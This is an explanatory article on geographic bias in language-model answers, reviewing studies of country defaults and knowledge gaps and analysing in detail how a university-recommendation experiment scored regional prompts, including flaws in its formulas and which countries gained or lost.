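# Can regional prompts correct geographic bias in language-model answers, and when do they backfire?

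## Geographic bias and the idea of correcting it by prompt

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on these models, and people ask them where to study, whom to consult and what the law allows. Their answers favour some countries over others. *Geographic bias* means systematic differences in how often a model mentions different countries or regions, or in how accurately or favourably it treats them.

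A user who notices the bias can try to correct it by adding a few words about place. Any wording that ties an answer to a place is a *regional prompt*, and the same request without that wording is the *base prompt*. Judging the correction requires comparing their answers on *coverage* (which countries appear, and how many of their institutions or people) and *quality* (how good the named items are by a stated measure, such as a ranking or a check that they exist). A regional prompt can improve coverage while lowering quality, or the reverse.

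### Where a default country comes from

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The probabilities come from the model's weights, millions or billions of numbers that the developer adjusts during training until the predictions fit a huge collection of text. After training, the weights stay fixed. If the training text mentions one country a thousand times as often as another, the probabilities will tend to reflect that.

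Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues (2023), in *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation*, measured this on ten models that are now old. They took the words "I live in", computed the probability of completing them with each of 127 countries, and divided each figure by the total:

p(country | "I live in") = p("I live in" + country) / sum of the same quantity over all 127 countries

GPT-2, a model from 2019, gave "I live in Canada" nine times the probability of "I live in Pakistan", although Pakistan has almost four times as many English speakers. In the study, a country counted as erased when its share of the world's English speakers was more than three times its share of the model's probability. Nigeria, Pakistan, Uganda, Madagascar and Eswatini were erased under all ten models.

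To look for the cause, they counted country mentions in the Pile, the text collection used to train one of the models, GPT-NeoX. Their erasure score adds up p_true × log(p_true / p_model) over the erased countries. A score of 0 means no country falls short by the factor of three. GPT-NeoX and the Pile both scored 0.46 against the population figures, but GPT-NeoX scored only 0.08 against the Pile's mention counts. This is a close correlation, but nobody retrained the model on a different mix of text to test whether the Pile was the cause. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) similarly reports that the model is more likely to recall a fact the more often it occurs in the training text.

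Recent text collections are far larger but still very uneven. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) used clues in web addresses to sort 30.9 billion web documents by language and country. They found 1.33 billion documents in British English and 546 in Chichewa from Malawi. They could place only 25.6% of the documents, and Malawians also write in English, so the 546 documents are not everything Malawi has online. The sources are often narrow too. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes one of the two collections sorted in *FineWeb-CLaR*. For 70% of that collection's 1,868 combinations of language and script, more than half the documents come from Bible or Wikipedia sites. A model can learn a language's grammar from a Bible translation, but very little about its speakers' universities or tax offices.

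Choosing words from a model's probabilities can increase the skew further. If the software always picks the most likely token, a place that is only slightly more likely than the others becomes the answer every time. In *Geographic Bias and Diversity in AI Evaluation*, Liu, Janowicz and colleagues (2026) call the places that recur as a result "defaults". For example, ChatGPT-4o favours Canada when repeatedly asked to name one country. Answers generally vary more at a higher temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks. Canada is unlikely to be the country that web text mentions most, so word counts probably do not explain every default, and the later stages of training seem to matter too.

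### How large the default is

The answer to "What is the emergency phone number?" depends on the country, but people who ask it usually don't name one. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) built a test called LocQA from 44 such questions. Annotators translated them into 12 languages and supplied the correct answers for 49 language-country pairs. The team then asked 32 models the questions without naming a country.

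Their measure of American bias covers the 11 languages other than English. It is the share of responses that include the US answer minus the share expected by coincidence. The subtraction is necessary because, for example, Indonesia and the United States both set the drinking age at 21, so a reply of "21" to a question in Indonesian isn't evidence of American bias. On average, the US answer appeared in 50% of responses, against an expected 26%. The gap ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 42 percentage points for Grok 4.

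Models replaced the local fact with an American one in 6.5% of responses, so the average gap of 24 points does not mean that a quarter of users get a wrong answer. One model, asked in French when "the constitution" was signed, gave the date for the American one. The most common pattern, in 17.5% of responses, was a correct local answer with an unrequested American one added, as when a model answered a question in Korean about dialling codes with +82 and then +1. In another 8.7%, several answers were valid and the model gave the one that matches the United States.

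LocQA also compares countries that share a language. In Spanish, models gave answers for the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina more often than those countries' share of the correct answers would warrant, and answers for Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador less often. In French, they favoured France over Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Population explains part of this. On a scale where 1 means proportionate treatment, a tenfold larger population was associated with a score about 0.19 higher, and the fitted curve accounts for 41% of the variation between countries. This is a warning for regional prompts, because asking in Spanish already hints at a place and that hint helps Mexico more than Honduras.

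Part of the American default seems to arise when developers turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. In every model family that Mor-Lan and colleagues compared, the assistant version showed more US bias than the raw version, but the imbalance among countries that share a language tended to shrink. Assistants list more alternatives per question, and the one they add is very often the American one.

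LocQA shows which country a model falls back on, but reveals less about how much the model has stored about other countries. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring this, with more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions, most of them from school, university and licensing exams in 86 countries. Each question exists in its original language and in English translation. The paper defines a question as "knowledge-dark" if a pool of 23 models scores at or below chance (25% with four options) in both versions. Of the questions about a fixed fact tied to one place, 13.6% are knowledge-dark. The figure is 34.2% of 5,708 questions for Ghana and 30.0% of 8,406 for Nigeria.

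The share of dark questions is only a rough marker of missing knowledge. The exams differ in subject and difficulty from country to country, and Romanou and colleagues warn against using the test to compare what models know about different countries. Most of the models they evaluated were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and many are small, so a leading commercial model may well answer questions that these models get wrong. For Ghana, the models score significantly below chance on about half of the dark questions, which means that they converge on the same wrong option. A misleading association or a faulty answer key could explain this, but blind guessing would not.

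Requests for recommendations often have no single correct answer, so geographic bias appears as a preference for some places over others. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) found that ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek all put the United States first more often than any other travel destination and favoured American universities over Asian ones. Travel advice for poorer countries also names fewer places and gives less detail, according to earlier work summarised in *Web search in Latin America* (2026).

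### Forms of regional prompt

A *region constraint*, such as "Suggest universities accessible from my location", limits which answers are acceptable. A *location statement*, such as "I live in Turkey", gives the user's location but leaves open whether it matters to the request. A user can also ask for a persona, such as by telling the model to answer as a person in Kenya would, whether or not the user has been there. The user writes all of these and can reword or drop them in the next message.

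The company that runs the service can also add a country before the user's message, perhaps taken from account settings or a network address, and the user may never see it. Romanou and colleagues do something similar in their test. They name the country each exam question comes from in the system instruction, the text that a developer places before the user's words.

These differences affect scoring. A scorer can check an answer against a region constraint, for example by checking whether a recommended university is within reach. A location statement is harder to score because its proper effect depends on the question. It should change restaurant advice but not the answer to an arithmetic problem. A persona calls for opinions as well as facts, and any claim about what "a Kenyan" thinks needs evidence about Kenyans. When the platform sets the location, users may not have wanted local answers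 at all.

None of these forms changes the model's weights, as retraining does. Schwöbel and colleagues trained GPT-2 further, using their erasure score as a penalty. Erasure fell sharply, even for wordings held back from the training, though less so when those wordings used unfamiliar verbs. The model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts ordinary text, worsened by about 5%. Only someone who has the weights can make such a change, and it then applies to every user of that version. A prompt needs no further training and affects a single conversation, but it has to work with what the model has already learned.

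### Latent knowledge and absent knowledge

That limit matters because a model can leave a country out of an answer for two reasons. It may have stored the relevant information but not give it by default. This is *latent knowledge*, and a suitable prompt can bring it out. Or the model may lack the information, in which case the best possible outcome is "I don't know", but the model is more likely to substitute a fact about a neighbouring country or invent one. We can't tell from the default answer alone which reason applies.

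In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested separately whether a model had stored a fact from Wikipedia and whether the model could recall that fact. They counted a fact as stored if the model, shown the passage leading up to it, could supply the fact either by completing the sentence or by answering a question placed at that point. Then they asked about the fact without the passage, in two phrasings and in both directions (where did this band first play, and which band first played here), and counted it as known only if the model got every version right.

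Across 2,150 facts, the strongest models had stored 95–98% but failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third when they had to answer immediately. Recall was worst for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited, but it could directly recall only 63.3% of the stored facts from the least-visited pages, compared with 84.6% from the most-visited. When allowed to write out intermediate reasoning before answering, models designed for such reasoning recovered 40–65% of the stored facts they had otherwise failed to recall.

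This is encouraging for regional prompts, with two reservations. First, rephrasing a question made no significant difference in these tests, while the surrounding passage or time to reason did help. A regional prompt would therefore have to work by supplying context, and merely rewording the request should do little. Second, even the obscure subjects in these tests had Wikipedia pages, and a small college or a local custom may have left no comparable trace in the training text.

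The exam questions in INCLUDE-2.0 suggest that models store some regional facts they fail to retrieve and may lack others. The four leading commercial models were 4.3 to 9.7 points more accurate on region-specific questions in the original language than in English, which suggests that the language of a prompt can help models retrieve stored facts, though poor translation could explain some of the gap. Experiments with location statements also find that models have local knowledge that does not appear in their answers by default. The dark questions are the best candidates for knowledge the models actually lack, because the pool of models did no better than chance on them even though the instruction named the country and the correct answer was among the four options.

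### What restriction alone can do

Suppose a region has three countries, which receive 6%, 1% and 0.2% of a model's default answers. The other 92.8% go to the rest of the world. A perfect region constraint would remove every answer from outside the region and change nothing else. Each country's new share would then be its old share divided by the regional total of 7.2%.

| Country (invented) | Default share | Share after perfect restriction | Chance of appearing in ten answers, before | Chance of appearing in ten answers, after |
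|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional hub | 6% | 83% | 46% | nearly 100% |
| Middle country | 1% | 14% | 10% | 78% |
| Smallest country | 0.2% | 3% | 2% | 25% |

The last two columns assume ten independent answers. All three countries' shares grow by the same factor, about 14, so the hub remains thirty times as likely to appear as the smallest country. Of the 93 percentage points the region gains, 77 go to the hub. A user in the smallest country who asks ten times for something in the region has a three-in-four chance of seeing nothing from home. If the software always picks the most likely answer, every answer comes from the hub. A score that only counts answers from inside the region would still show complete success, so an experiment such as the one on university recommendations has to measure each country separately.

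Naming the smallest country outright, instead of the region, would get around this arithmetic, provided that the model has something stored about it.

Real models do not restrict their answers perfectly to the named region either. When Mor-Lan and colleagues reran their questions with a label in front, such as "Locale: Mexico", the models still gave some American answers. Among models that got more than 70% right, the more accurate ones gave the US answer in a larger share of their mistakes. In the invented region, if a fifth of the answers still came from outside, the three shares would fall to about 67%, 11% and 2%. A real prompt may also shift the balance inside the region by bringing out latent knowledge of one country and not another, and the direction of that shift cannot be calculated from the default shares.

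## The university recommendation experiment: design and scoring

In *Where Should I Study?*, Shailya, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested how a region constraint affects university advice. The set-up is simple, but the scoring is more complicated, and some of the paper's most striking figures, such as a score of zero for India, depend on details of the formulas.

### The simulated students and their prompts

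The team invented 360 students, one for every combination of 40 nationalities, three economic classes (low, moderate and high) and three genders (male, female and transgender). Africa, Asia and Europe have eight nationalities each, North America and the Caribbean together have six, and South America and Oceania have five each. In the base prompt, a final-year undergraduate states a gender, a nationality and a financial background, and asks for three universities and programmes "where I have a good chance of acceptance". The student gives no grades, budget or subject.

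The regional prompt adds the sentence "Suggest universities that are regionally accessible from my location". It doesn't name a region, and the student has given only a nationality, not a location, so the model has to assume that a Kenyan student lives in Kenya. It also has to decide whether Kenya's region is East Africa or the whole continent, and whether "accessible" means near, affordable or easy to get a visa for. A poor answer could come from a misreading at any of these steps, even if the model knows the universities well.

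The base prompt already states a nationality, which is a strong hint about place. The experiment therefore measures what a region constraint adds to that hint, which is probably less than it would add to a prompt with no hint. A third prompt replaced the region constraint with a field of study and a strong academic record, to test whether the recommended programmes suit the student.

The experiment tested three models with 7 to 8 billion weights each: Llama-3.1-8B from Meta, Gemma-7B from Google and Mistral-7B from the French company Mistral AI. Shailya and colleagues chose small models partly because such models are practical for real chatbots, and warn that the findings may not extend to larger or closed models. This caveat matters more now because the chatbots most people use at the end of 2026 run on far more capable models than Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta released in July 2024.

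Because answers vary from run to run, each model answered each prompt ten times per student, at a temperature of 0.75. That makes 3,600 answers per model and prompt, or 10,800 recommendations at three per answer. The base prompt actually produced 6,900 recommendations from Gemma, 10,994 from Mistral and 13,176 from Llama, so many answers did not yield exactly three usable names. Llama had nearly twice as many chances as Gemma to mention a rarely named country, which inflates its coverage.

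Using invented students makes it possible to compare two who differ only in nationality, but it also makes the experiment less realistic. By the paper's own account, the profiles leave out scholarships, dual-degree plans, personal constraints, language proficiency and disability.

### Scoring advice to one student

The Demographic Representation Score (DRS) rates how well a recommended university fits the student. It has three parts, each between 0 and 1. The first is accessibility, which falls exponentially with distance:

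Acc = e^(−λ × d)

Here d is the distance in kilometres between the capital of the student's country and the capital of the university's country, and λ sets how fast the score falls. λ is 0.0001 for high-class, 0.0005 for moderate-class and 0.001 for low-class students.

| Distance between capitals | High class | Moderate class | Low class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 km (same country) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 km | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
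| 3,000 km | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 6,000 km | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| 12,000 km | 0.30 | 0.002 | under 0.00001 |

At 6,000 km, roughly the distance from London to Washington, the same university is fairly accessible to the richest student, at 0.55, and almost out of reach for the other two. Shailya and colleagues wanted moderate-class students to score between 0.2 and 0.6 at 6,000 to 8,000 km, but the λ they assigned to that class gives 0.05 at 6,000 km and 0.02 at 8,000 km. The formula therefore treats moderate-class students as far less mobile than the team intended. To hit the target, λ would have to lie between about 0.000085 and 0.0002, a range that includes the value they assigned to the high class.

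Distance is also a crude stand-in for cost and visas. Washington and Mexico City are each about 1,800 km from Havana, so a Cuban student's accessibility score is about the same for the United States as for Mexico. Every university in the student's own country scores a perfect 1, whatever its fees. According to the paper, the decay values are rules of thumb and may not reflect real financial or visa barriers.

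The paper reports an average accessibility of 0.125 for Gemma's advice to high-class students, which the stated formula alone cannot produce. No two capitals can be more than about 20,000 km apart, so a high-class student's accessibility cannot fall below e^(−2), or 0.135. The software may have given zero to universities it could not locate, or it may have used one decay value for all students.

The second part, reputation, comes from the QS World University Rankings, an annual list by the British company Quacquarelli Symonds:

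Rep = (1,200 − rank) / (1,200 − 1)

The top university scores 1 and the 600th scores 0.5. Any university ranked beyond 1,200, or not ranked at all, scores 0.

The third part is academic alignment. A larger Llama model, with some manual checking, labelled each recommended programme with one or more of five broad subject areas. The score is the number of areas shared by the student's interests and the programmes, divided by the number that appear in either. The team notes that this labelling is noisy for interdisciplinary programmes.

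The paper defines DRS as the average of three parts, but most of its DRS figures average only accessibility and reputation, probably because the base and regional prompts mention no subject. In one place, the paper gives Llama's base score as 0.5812, the mean of 0.3146 and 0.8479. Elsewhere it gives 0.3875, the sum of those two numbers divided by three. Llama ranks above Mistral (0.4570) on the first figure but below it on the second. The comparison of base and regional prompts consistently uses the two-part average, apart from a small discrepancy for Gemma.

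Suppose a model recommends either the University of Lagos or Oxford to a Nigerian student. Lagos is in the student's own country, so its accessibility is 1. It is in the QS band from 1,001 to 1,200, and the middle of that band gives a reputation of about 0.08. Its DRS is therefore 0.54 for every class. Oxford ranks third, which gives it a reputation of 0.998, and London is about 4,800 km from Abuja. Oxford's DRS is 0.81 for the high-class student, well above Lagos, 0.54 for the moderate-class student, which ties with Lagos, and 0.50 for the low-class student, slightly below Lagos.

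None of these numbers measures the chance of admission, which is what the student asked about. A model that answers the question by suggesting less selective universities gets a lower reputation score.

### Scoring a country

The Geographic Representation Score (GRS) rates a model's treatment of a country. It pools the answers to all the students, whatever their nationality. The Philippines has a score, for example, although none of the 360 students is Filipino. The calculation goes as follows:

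share named = the country's universities named at least once / the country's universities in the catalogue

size = the country's universities in the catalogue / all 1,503 universities in the catalogue

breadth = share named / size, with a maximum of 1

reputational coverage = average reputation of the country's named universities, weighted by how often the model named each

GRS = √(breadth × reputational coverage)

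Dividing by "size" is meant to stop countries with many universities from dominating, and the paper adds a millionth to size to prevent division by zero. The last step multiplies the two components, so a zero in either makes the whole score zero.

These are Llama's results under the base prompt for three countries:

| | Canada | Nigeria | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities in the catalogue | 30 | 2 | 46 |
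| Named by Llama | 21 | 2 | 1 |
| Share named | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.022 |
| Size | 0.020 | 0.0013 | 0.031 |
| Share named / size | 35 | about 750 | 0.71 |
| Breadth, after the cap | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Reputational coverage | 0.935 | 0.083 | 0 |
| GRS | 0.967 | 0.288 | 0 |

The fifth row shows how easily a country can get full marks for breadth. If a country has n universities in the catalogue and the model names one, the share named is 1/n and the size is n/1,503. Dividing the share by the size gives 1,503/n², which is at least 1 when n is 38 or less, so any country that small gets full marks once the model names a single university. Most countries fall under this limit, since QS (2024) counted 106 higher education systems in its June 2024 ranking, with an average of about 14 universities each. For these countries, GRS is the square root of the average reputation of the universities the model named.

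Full breadth is harder to reach for countries with more listed universities, because the number a model must name grows with the square of the number listed. India needs 2, the United Kingdom, with 90 listed, needs 6, and the United States, with 197, needs 26. Gemma scored 0.890 for the United States after naming 21 universities, and 0.985 for Canada after naming 7.

For smaller countries, naming more universities can lower the score. Gemma's 7 Canadian universities scored higher than Mistral's 17 (0.959) or Llama's 21 (0.967), because the longer lists included lower-ranked universities. A model could beat all three by naming only the University of Toronto, which was 25th in the world according to the University of Toronto's *U of T ranked second among North American public universities* (2024). Its score would be √(1,175/1,200), or 0.9895, exactly the figure the paper reports for Canada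 in all three models under the regional prompt. GRS can therefore rise while students hear about fewer universities.

The score also does not depend on how often a model recommends a country's universities, or to which students. A single mention of a top university in about ten thousand recommendations can raise a small country's score from 0 to nearly 1. A Japanese university counts for Japan whether the model suggested it to a student from Japan or from Ghana, so GRS does not measure whether a model obeyed the region constraint.

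The paper defines reputation within GRS on a national scale, where a country's best-ranked university gets 1 and its worst gets 0, so that countries without famous universities can still do well. The published numbers also do not seem to follow this rule, which matters for poorer countries. Nigeria's two listed universities share a band, so they cannot be scaled against each other. The reported score of 0.0829 matches the middle of the 1,001–1,200 band on the global scale, if the divisor is 1,200 rather than 1,199. Toronto's 0.9895 also fits the global scale, whereas the national scale would give it 1.

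If both universities are placed in the middle of their rank band, Nigeria cannot score above 0.29 on the global scale, even with the best possible recommendations. The paper reports 0.34 to 0.38 for Nigeria under the regional prompt, so it must have treated the ranks differently.

The scores also depend on which year's ranking is used. The paper cites the 2024 rankings, but its country counts match the edition QS released in June 2024 and labelled 2025. One edition earlier, both Nigerian universities were in the lowest class, 1,401 and beyond, according to TheCable's *No Nigerian varsity in top 1000 as QS releases 2025 rankings* (2024). With that older list, the same answers from Llama would have given Nigeria a score of zero.

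### Two ways to score zero

India scores zero in all three models under the base prompt, and the paper describes it as completely invisible. That description is fair for Gemma and Mistral, which named none of the 46 Indian universities in the catalogue. But Llama named one, and its breadth for India was 0.71. Its score was zero only because the reputation component was zero.

If the one university had been the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, ranked 118th, India's score would have been √(0.71 × 0.90), or 0.80, enough to move the country from "invisible" to "well represented".

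Either Llama's only Indian suggestion was a university ranked beyond 1,200, or the software failed to connect the name in the answer with its rank. The Press Information Bureau's *India Shines in QS World University Rankings (2025)* (2024), an Indian government factsheet, lists all 46 Indian institutions with their ranks. Seven lie beyond 1,200, including Osmania University and Pondicherry University. A matching failure is also plausible, because the factsheet gives names such as "Indian Institute of Technology Bombay (IITB)", and if the catalogue did too, a strict text comparison would miss an answer without the abbreviation. It would also be odd for a model to suggest one of India's lowest-ranked listed universities and none of its famous institutes of technology.

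The students asked where they had a good chance of acceptance, not for a list of Indian universities, so neither kind of zero shows that a model lacks knowledge of those universities. Asking each model to name three universities in a specific country would distinguish unused knowledge from missing knowledge far better than a sentence about "my location" does.

### The ranking's own geographic tilt

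Both scores use QS rank as the measure of quality, and QS ranks only a small part of the world's universities. QS (2026) says it assesses over 8,000 institutions in a usual cycle and ranks around 1,500. To be ranked, an institution must be in the top 20% worldwide for academic reputation and have at least 100 papers over five years in Scopus, a database of academic publications. Surveys of academics and employers determine 45% of the ranking, and citations per faculty member another 20%.

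A university that teaches local students well but publishes little and has little reputation abroad will usually have no rank. ICIR's *Egypt, South Africa varsities outrank Nigeria in global rankings* reported that only three of about 300 Nigerian universities appeared in the QS edition of June 2025. The reputation formula gives the others zero, the same score as a university the model had made up. A zero therefore doesn't show whether a university exists, which is what matters most to a student trying to avoid bad advice.

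The country score seems to exclude unlisted universities. If it counted them as zero, even one among Llama's Nigerian suggestions would have pulled the weighted average below the 0.0829 of the two listed ones. A model could therefore recommend a wide range of suitable but unlisted Nigerian universities without raising its score.

There is still a case for using the QS ranking. A student who hopes to work abroad has good reason to care what foreign employers think of a degree, and Shailya and colleagues cite research linking a university's prestige to later outcomes. They also needed one list that covers many countries. They acknowledge that any bias in QS, particularly its limited coverage of emerging universities, directly affects their results.

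This bias runs in the same direction as the effect under study. A regional prompt is meant to move recommendations away from the United States and Britain, toward places where QS ranks fewer universities and ranks them lower. The highest-ranked African university, Cape Town, was 171st in the QS list, which gave it a reputation score of 0.86. If a model recommended only Nigerian universities to a Nigerian student, their reputation score could not exceed about 0.08, even if it picked the best of them every time. Some of the loss in measured quality under a regional prompt therefore comes from the scoring itself. Measuring how much comes from the model's choices would require comparing each recommendation with the best-ranked university the student could have reached under the regional constraint.

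## The university recommendation experiment: which countries gained and which lost

Telling these models a student's nationality does little to make them recommend universities nearer the student's home. Shailya and colleagues ran a shortened version of the experiment in which the student gave a nationality but no gender or financial background. All three models recommended universities in the United Kingdom most often to Nigerian students, and universities in the United Kingdom or the United States most often to Indian students. With the full base prompt, 52% to 80% of recommendations were for British and American universities, depending on the model. The team added the region constraint to see whether a user could correct this imbalance.

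### Coverage across all countries

In this table and the ones that follow, the figure before each arrow comes from the base prompt and the figure after it from the regional prompt.

| | Gemma | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 6,900 → 6,077 | 13,176 → 26,794 | 10,994 → 9,623 |
| Countries named | 22 → 37 | 61 → 60 | 27 → 43 |
| Different universities | 96 → 129 | 481 → 382 | 229 → 257 |
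| Different programmes | 296 → 127 | 1,309 → 423 | 814 → 245 |

With the constraint, Gemma named 15 more countries and Mistral 16 more, while making about 12% fewer recommendations, so the gain would probably be larger if the totals matched. Gemma went from 22 countries, or 17.4% of the world's by the paper's count, to 37, or about 29%. Even with the constraint, both models covered fewer countries than Llama did without it.

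Llama, by contrast, produced twice as many recommendations but named 99 fewer distinct universities, so the average number of mentions per university rose from 27 to 70.

Llama's total works out to more than seven names per answer instead of the three requested. Llama may have given more names than requested, or the software may have counted some answers twice. If the software double counted, Llama had no extra chances to name rare universities, but its list still shrank by a fifth.

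The range of programmes shrank by 57% in Gemma, 68% in Llama and 70% in Mistral, although the sentence added to the prompt doesn't mention subjects. The paper doesn't explain why. Other biases remained after the prompt changed, with the models still matching universities to the student's income and steering transgender students towards stereotyped fields.

### Gains and losses in eleven countries

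For country scores (GRS), the paper compares the two prompts in eleven selected countries.

| Country | Gemma | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.98 → 0.99 | 0.97 → 0.99 | 0.96 → 0.99 |
| Australia | 0 → 0.99 | 0.95 → 0.77 | 0.95 → 0.99 |
| Italy | 0.90 → 0 | 0.81 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Japan | 0.97 → 0 | 0.86 → 0 | 0 → 0.29 |
| Germany | 0 → 0 | 0.92 → 0 | 0.98 → 0 |
| Ghana | 0 → 0.52 | 0.52 → 0.58 | 0.52 → 0.53 |
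| Nigeria | 0 → 0.34 | 0.29 → 0.38 | 0 → 0.37 |
| South Africa | 0.92 → 0 | 0.84 → 0 | 0.86 → 0 |
| Philippines | 0.85 → 0 | 0.68 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| India | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Brazil | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

The regional prompt raised the score in 12 of the 33 country-model pairs, lowered it in 12 and left it at zero in 9. The falls were much bigger than the rises. Eleven of the 12 falls ended at zero; the exception was Australia in Llama. Only five of the rises started from zero, and most of the other seven were small, such as Canada's 0.5% in Gemma. The number of pairs with a score above zero fell from 19 under the base prompt to 13 under the regional prompt.

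Under the constraint, Ghana, Nigeria and Canada rose in every model, South Africa fell to zero in every model, and India and Brazil stayed at zero. Australia and Japan rose in some models and fell in others, so a user could not have predicted the effect from the country alone. These results do not fit a simple correction of Western bias, which would have raised poorer countries at the expense of richer ones.

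The table leaves out the United States and Britain, which dominated the base answers, so it doesn't show whether their share fell. According to the paper's description of its charts, the constraint reduced the Western bias, but all three models still favoured prestigious Western universities.

The eleven countries in the table also make coverage look worse than it was. Llama lost five of them and gained none, yet its total fell only from 61 countries to 60, so at least four countries outside the table must have appeared for the first time. The same subtraction gives at least 16 new countries each for Gemma and Mistral. These counts assume that a score of zero means the model named no university in that country, which is not always true. The paper doesn't identify the new countries, so most of the countries that benefited from the constraint are unknown.

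### What the gains consist of

The paper doesn't break the regional scores down into breadth and reputation, but some arithmetic recovers part of the breakdown. For a country with 38 or fewer listed universities, the score is the square root of the average reputation of the universities named. Working backwards gives their average QS rank:

average rank = 1,200 × (1 − GRS²)

| Implied average rank | Gemma | Llama | Mistral |
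|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 36 → 25 | 78 → 25 | 97 → 25 |
| Australia | none → 13 | 127 → 482 | 113 → 19 |
| Ghana | none → 875 | 875 → 799 | 875 → 859 |
| Nigeria | none → 1,061 | 1,100 → 1,027 | none → 1,034 |

Toronto, Canada's best-ranked university, was 25th, so an average of 25 means that the models recommended no other Canadian university. If that average is taken at face value, the constraint reduced each model's Canadian recommendations to Toronto alone, and the score went up.

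This result is hard to take at face value. Each model answered the Canadian students 90 times (nine students, ten runs each). A model asked for three accessible universities is very unlikely to keep suggesting Toronto without ever suggesting McGill or British Columbia. More likely, the software processed the two sets of answers differently.

Gemma's Australian recommendations have an average rank of 13, which matches the rank of the University of Melbourne. Shailya and colleagues see Australia's rise as one sign of latent knowledge that needs explicit direction. But Australia was already third among Gemma's top destinations when the prompt gave only a nationality, so leaving out gender and income was enough to bring up Australian universities without a regional prompt.

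Australia's fall in Llama may not be a loss for students. The average world rank of Llama's Australian suggestions dropped from 127th to about 482nd, but the students had asked for universities where they had a good chance of acceptance, and for many of them one ranked 482nd is probably the better answer.

Ghana gained only slightly in Llama and Mistral. In Mistral, its average rank improved from 875th to 859th, a difference too small for applicants to notice. The change was larger in Gemma, which went from naming no Ghanaian university that could be scored to naming at least one.

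Nigeria's gains in Gemma and Mistral are of the same kind, but its gain in Llama is doubtful. Llama had already named both Nigerian universities in the catalogue, and since they share a rank band, naming them again could not raise the score. The paper labels this change "New", although Llama's score rose 32% from a base of 0.288. All three Nigerian gains would also disappear under the previous year's QS list, which placed both universities beyond the 1,200 cut-off, according to TheCable.

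Japan's score in Mistral rose from zero to 0.2880, the same as Nigeria's base score in Llama. That score is consistent with universities ranked between 1,001 and 1,200. If Mistral did name universities in that range, it went from naming no Japanese universities to naming some of the lowest-ranked ones on the list, while still omitting Tokyo and Kyoto.

### Less prestige and little more proximity

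The scores for individual students moved more consistently than the country scores.

| | Gemma | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | 0.592 → 0.301 (−49%) | 0.848 → 0.545 (−36%) | 0.736 → 0.496 (−33%) |
| Accessibility | 0.134 → 0.149 (+12%) | 0.315 → 0.397 (+26%) | 0.179 → 0.167 (−7%) |
| DRS | 0.366 → 0.225 (−39%) | 0.581 → 0.471 (−19%) | 0.457 → 0.332 (−27%) |

DRS here averages only reputation and accessibility, so its fall depends on weighting the two equally. Llama lost 0.30 points of reputation and gained 0.08 of accessibility, so a student who valued accessibility about four times as much as reputation would prefer its regional advice. For Gemma, the ratio would have to be about nineteen to one. For Mistral, both scores fell, so the regional advice is worse under any weighting.

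Part of the drop in reputation reflects the geographic tilt of the QS ranking. The average also doesn't show what kind of drop it was, since Gemma's score would halve if every suggestion became half as prestigious or if half the suggestions were replaced by unranked universities.

The accessibility results are more surprising, since the added sentence asked for accessibility. A university in the student's own country scores 1, so the average scores mean that at most 15% of suggestions in Gemma, 17% in Mistral and 40% in Llama could be from the student's own country. If all the suggested universities were equally far from the students, the averages would correspond to a distance of about 8,400 km for Gemma, down from 9,400; 2,400 km for Llama, down from 3,300; and 7,400 km for Mistral, up from 6,900.

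These ceilings hold only if the software located every university. The team took locations from the QS catalogue, so the software had none for unlisted universities. It may have given those universities zero, as Gemma's impossibly low average for high-class students suggests. If so, a suitable local college would score zero on both measures, and a regional prompt that worked perfectly could lower both scores. The models may therefore have followed the request much better than the table suggests.

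Mistral's 7% fall in accessibility is probably too small to be meaningful. The paper gives no margins of error, although they could have been calculated from the ten runs per student. Under the base prompt, Mistral's accessibility was 0.197 for women, 0.183 for men and 0.156 for transgender students, a spread more than three times as large as the fall. The safest reading is that accessibility didn't change, so Mistral named 16 more countries without bringing its suggestions measurably closer to the students who asked.

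### Why a country might fall to zero

Each list has only three universities, so each local suggestion displaces a foreign one. This could explain the result for the Philippines. None of the simulated students was Filipino, so Philippine universities could appear only as foreign options.

Displacement doesn't explain the results for South Africa, Italy, Japan or Germany, because each had nine students of its own and therefore 90 answers per model. If a model had only a 5% chance of naming a ranked South African university each time a South African student asked, the chance of it never naming one in 90 independent answers would be about 1 in 100. Yet three models never named one. Llama gave seven names per answer, so it should have had room to include local universities.

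The wording of the constraint may also explain the results, because "regionally accessible" was ambiguous. German universities should have been recommended to German students if the phrase meant the student's own country, and to Polish and French students if it meant neighbouring countries, yet Germany scored zero in all three models. South Africa should have done well if the phrase meant the student's continent, because eight of the nationalities were African and the University of Cape Town was Africa's highest-ranked university.

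The models might also have interpreted access as the use of English in higher education. Canada, Australia, Ghana and Nigeria, the four countries that scored in every model under the regional prompt, all use English this way. But so do South Africa, India and the Philippines, which scored nothing. No single reading of the sentence explains all the results.

Limited knowledge cannot explain most of the collapses either. Under the base prompt, Llama named all 11 South African universities in the catalogue, Mistral six and Gemma four, so all three models had stored some of the names. Missing knowledge could still explain the results for India and Brazil, which scored zero under both prompts. The experiment didn't test this, because no prompt asked directly for universities in either country.

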